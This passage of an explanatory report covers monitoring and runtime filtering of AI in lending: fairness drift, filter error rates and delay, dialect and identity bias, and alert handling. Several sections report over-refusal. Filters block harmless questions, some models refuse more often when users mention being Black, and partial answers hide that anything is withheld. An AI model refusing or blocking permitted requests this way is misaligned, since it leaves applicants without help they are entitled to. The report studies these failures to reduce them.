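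The evidence for lending is partly simulated. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tested a credit model over several years that included an artificial recession. The gap in approval rates between racial groups varied from about 1 to 3 percentage points. Among people who would have repaid, the gap varied from about 1 to 8 points. Recalibration based on group differences narrowed the overall approval gap by 2.6 points without making the model less accurate, but a lender that adjusted scores by race would face the legal problem described in the section on audits.

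Fairness can change while every output stays the same. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied the property valuations that determine tax bills in Cook County, Illinois. In the county's southern suburbs in 2017, a home that sold for twice as much as another was valued about 27% lower relative to its price, so owners of cheap homes paid too much tax. Prices then rose fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, and the difference shrank to about 23% before the county revalued any homes.

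A new machine-learning model removed about half of this bias in Chicago in 2021. The same model made no detectable difference in the southern suburbs in 2023. Its training data came from a boom that stalled that year, so it overvalued the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest. An auditor who checked the model in only one of these places would have misjudged it.

Liu concludes that audits should be timed to market changes instead of a fixed schedule, and notes that none of the audit rules the paper examines takes this approach. The EU's AI Act requires providers to collect performance data throughout a system's life but sets no triggers for a review. The lender could set its own triggers, such as a one-point rise in interest rates or the closure of a large local employer.

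### How runtime filters work

Monitoring finds patterns across many cases, which is too late for the applicant who has just read a false promise from the assistant. A filter can check her message before it reaches the language model, and check the answer before it reaches her. There are four common methods:

- Rules look for particular words, patterns or formats, such as a bank card number. They are fast and predictable, but they miss unexpected wording and stop innocent matches.
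- Classifiers are small models trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. They give each message a score, and the organisation chooses the score at which to block.
- A second language model can act as a judge by reading the text alongside a written policy. It takes more account of context, but it is slower and costs more.
- Source checks compare the claims in an answer with the documents the software retrieved. They can catch an answer that contradicts the lending policy, but not a policy that is itself out of date.

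*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on messages to and from its customer-facing agents. The filter uses one list of what an agent is for and another of what it must refuse. The first list alone blocked too much, since nobody can write down every legitimate request. Before the filter blocks anything, it runs in "shadow mode", recording what it would have stopped so that staff can correct the lists. On the researchers' own test set, it let through 4.7% of the messages it should have stopped, compared with 25.0% for a general-purpose language model doing the same job.

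Shadow mode would suit the lender too. Two weeks would cover about 11,500 messages, enough to show which ordinary questions about debt or fraud the filter wrongly flags.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose 0.5% of the assistant's 300,000 messages a year break the lender's rules, for instance by containing threats or another person's bank details. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

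| | Messages | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Break the rules | 1,500 | 1,425 |
| Harmless | 298,500 | 5,970 |
| Total | 300,000 | 7,395 |

Four in five blocks are mistakes, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. The filter is worth using only if stopping one harmful message justifies about four wrongful blocks. Cutting the share of harmless messages blocked from 2% to 0.2% would reduce the mistakes to 597, and seven in ten blocks would then be correct.

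A vendor could report that 98% of this same filter's blocks are correct if it tested the filter on equal numbers of good and bad messages. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that 73% of its own filter's blocks were correct on a deliberately difficult test set, and similarly warns against expecting that figure in ordinary use without measuring it on ordinary messages.

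Many filters have error rates above 2% in tests. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filter models, and one of the better balanced wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless prompts and missed 9.6% of harmful ones. Specialist language causes more errors. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that filters in business and regulatory settings wrongly flag harmless questions that contain sensitive terms, and identifies this as a critical failing. A filter could likewise flag applicants who ask the assistant what counts as fraud on a loan form.

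Providers sometimes knowingly use filters that also block harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched its language model Claude Fable 5 with filters that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, because it considered help with a biological weapon far worse than frustrated users. In August, Anthropic retrained the filters and reported about 85% fewer diversions in its tests.

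A low average can hide heavy blocking of particular tasks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that under 5% of sessions were affected during the launch period, while *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% diversion rate on one programming test. The lender should therefore count blocks by topic. It also has less reason to accept so many mistaken blocks, because a wrong answer about a loan is much less dangerous than a weapon.

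### Delay

A filter makes every user wait, even though most have done nothing wrong. The delay depends mostly on how much text the filter generates. The models in *RealGuard* (2026) took 27 to 57 milliseconds per check, while a filter that wrote out its reasoning before deciding took 792. A layered system of rules, a classifier and judge models in *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) finished 95% of its checks within 118 milliseconds, a delay that someone chatting with a lender would not notice.

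Chained checks by large models can be slow. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), they raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, though they wrongly blocked only 0.1% of harmless inputs. If every answer from the lender's assistant took 14 seconds longer, applicants would wait almost 1,200 extra hours a year in total. A sensible arrangement is to check everything with fast rules and a classifier, and send only the doubtful cases to a judge model.

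### Who gets blocked

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmless image descriptions in several English dialects, then ran them through filters made for image generators. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the descriptions in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate was almost unchanged for Indian English and lower for Jamaican English. Random typing errors did not explain the pattern. Retraining on equal amounts of each dialect removed it, so the likely cause was too little dialect text in the original training data. Another filter, from OpenAI, rarely flagged harmless text but missed slightly more harmful text in some dialects, which leaves those speakers less protected.

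Mentioning one's identity can also trigger a filter. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found that three filter models flagged web sentences about transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about people who are not transgender. Two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the flagged sentences in a sample, although the researchers had chosen the sample to include many disagreements. At the lender, the applicant most at risk of being flagged might be someone explaining why her payslips and passport carry different names.

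Language models refuse some requests themselves, independently of any separate filter. In Haq and Saldías's *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), two models refused requests on sensitive topics more often when the user said he was Black. Writing the instruction in a dialect without stating an identity did not have this effect. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found gaps between groups of up to 1.16 percentage points in one model and 2.16 in another, after allowing for how often each group appeared in harmful prompts. Naming a group was sometimes enough to make a model refuse a harmless request.

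Audits often miss such gaps because, according to *Position*, many of them examine only the text a model generates and discard refusals as missing data. The lender can check the filter with the paired test from its fairness audit. It would run 500 real questions through the filter in two dialects, or with and without a mention of identity, and count how often the filter's decision changes.

### What people do after a refusal

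Companies can rarely run experiments on refusals, since they would have to answer requests they consider risky. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness in language models instead. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers an almost identical one, so comparing what users did next comes close to an experiment. Kireyev had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 combinations of model and conversation log. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, and in one of them Kireyev suspects that persistent users were retrying.

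Many of the models were old, and the method would give misleading results if something Kireyev did not measure affected both refusals and users' persistence. People who need a loan may also be more persistent than people chatting for fun. Still, even if only one in ten of the lender's wrongful blocks ended a conversation, that would be about 600 a year, and some of those people might never apply.

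The wording of a refusal affects how people react to it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people different responses to the same requests. General information without specific details drew less than half as many negative reactions as a flat refusal. The lender should be careful about copying this approach, because those partial answers were deliberately vague and didn't disclose that anything was being held back. An applicant is better off reading, "I can't answer that here. A colleague can, and I have passed on your question."

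Hiding a filter also reduces transparency. According to a statement reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic apologised for safeguards that users could not see and made them visible, although it expected this to cause more wrongful blocks for a time. Filters can also reduce users' privacy. Forrester reports that Anthropic required all traffic to the model to be retained for 30 days. A lender renting the model would have to explain this to applicants.

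### Answering an alert

An alert is useful only if a particular person has to respond to it and has the authority to act. The lender could divide the work like this:

| Alert | Who responds, and how soon | First question | Strongest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk band grows | Data scientist, two days | Have applicants changed, or has the data? | Suspend the model if its inputs are wrong |
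| More missed payments than predicted | Data scientist and credit manager, one week | In which risk bands? | Recalibrate or retrain |
| Gap between groups widens | Data scientist and compliance officer, one week | Did it begin with a new version? | Return to the old version, or suspend the model |
| Blocks double in a day | Engineer on call, one hour | Did someone change a rule? | Restore the previous filter |
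| Assistant promises someone a loan | Engineer on call, at once | How many others got the same answer? | Switch the assistant off |

Rolling back means restoring an earlier version, which works only if the new version caused the problem. If the economy has changed, last year's model will probably be worse. Recalibration adjusts the predicted risks to match recent loan defaults without changing the rest of the model. Retraining builds a new model. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) tests lending policies in which a drift score triggers recalibration, retraining or both.

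Staff should also check whether the measuring tool has changed. Many companies use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grader's provider may update it without notice. If grades then fall, the lender could roll back an assistant that is working properly, or dismiss a real fault as a change in the grader. Li proposes having the grader regularly re-mark a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Because the answers never change, any shift in the marks must come from the grader. This method correctly identified a switch to a new version of the grader in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the grader stricter instructions, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

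An organisation that switches a system off needs something to replace it. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, changes in patients and symptoms caused a hospital's sepsis model to issue 43% more alerts, and the hospital temporarily disabled it, according to research that Davis and colleagues cite. Doctors could still diagnose sepsis without the model. Without the lender's system, its officers would have to assess all 200 applications a day instead of only the 90 recommended refusals. At six minutes each, that would take 20 hours instead of nine. An old scorecard, kept in working order, could sort the simple cases while the system is off.

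It is harder to decide when a fairness gap justifies suspending the model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists this as an unsolved problem for researchers and policymakers. Suspension could widen the gap, since officers have preferences of their own. The lender should compare the model's gap with the gap in files that officers decide without a recommendation, and agree on a limit with its lawyer before an alert arrives.

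The lender needs a data scientist who understands repeated testing to set up the monitors, and an engineer to connect them to the logs. It also needs someone who knows lending to interpret the alerts, because only that person will recognise, for example, that a rise in risky applicants began the day a competitor stopped lending. Reading 100 of the assistant's answers a week, at two minutes each, costs about €5,200 a year. The assistant answers applicants at night and at weekends, so the lender also has to pay for an on-call employee who can switch it off without asking a manager.
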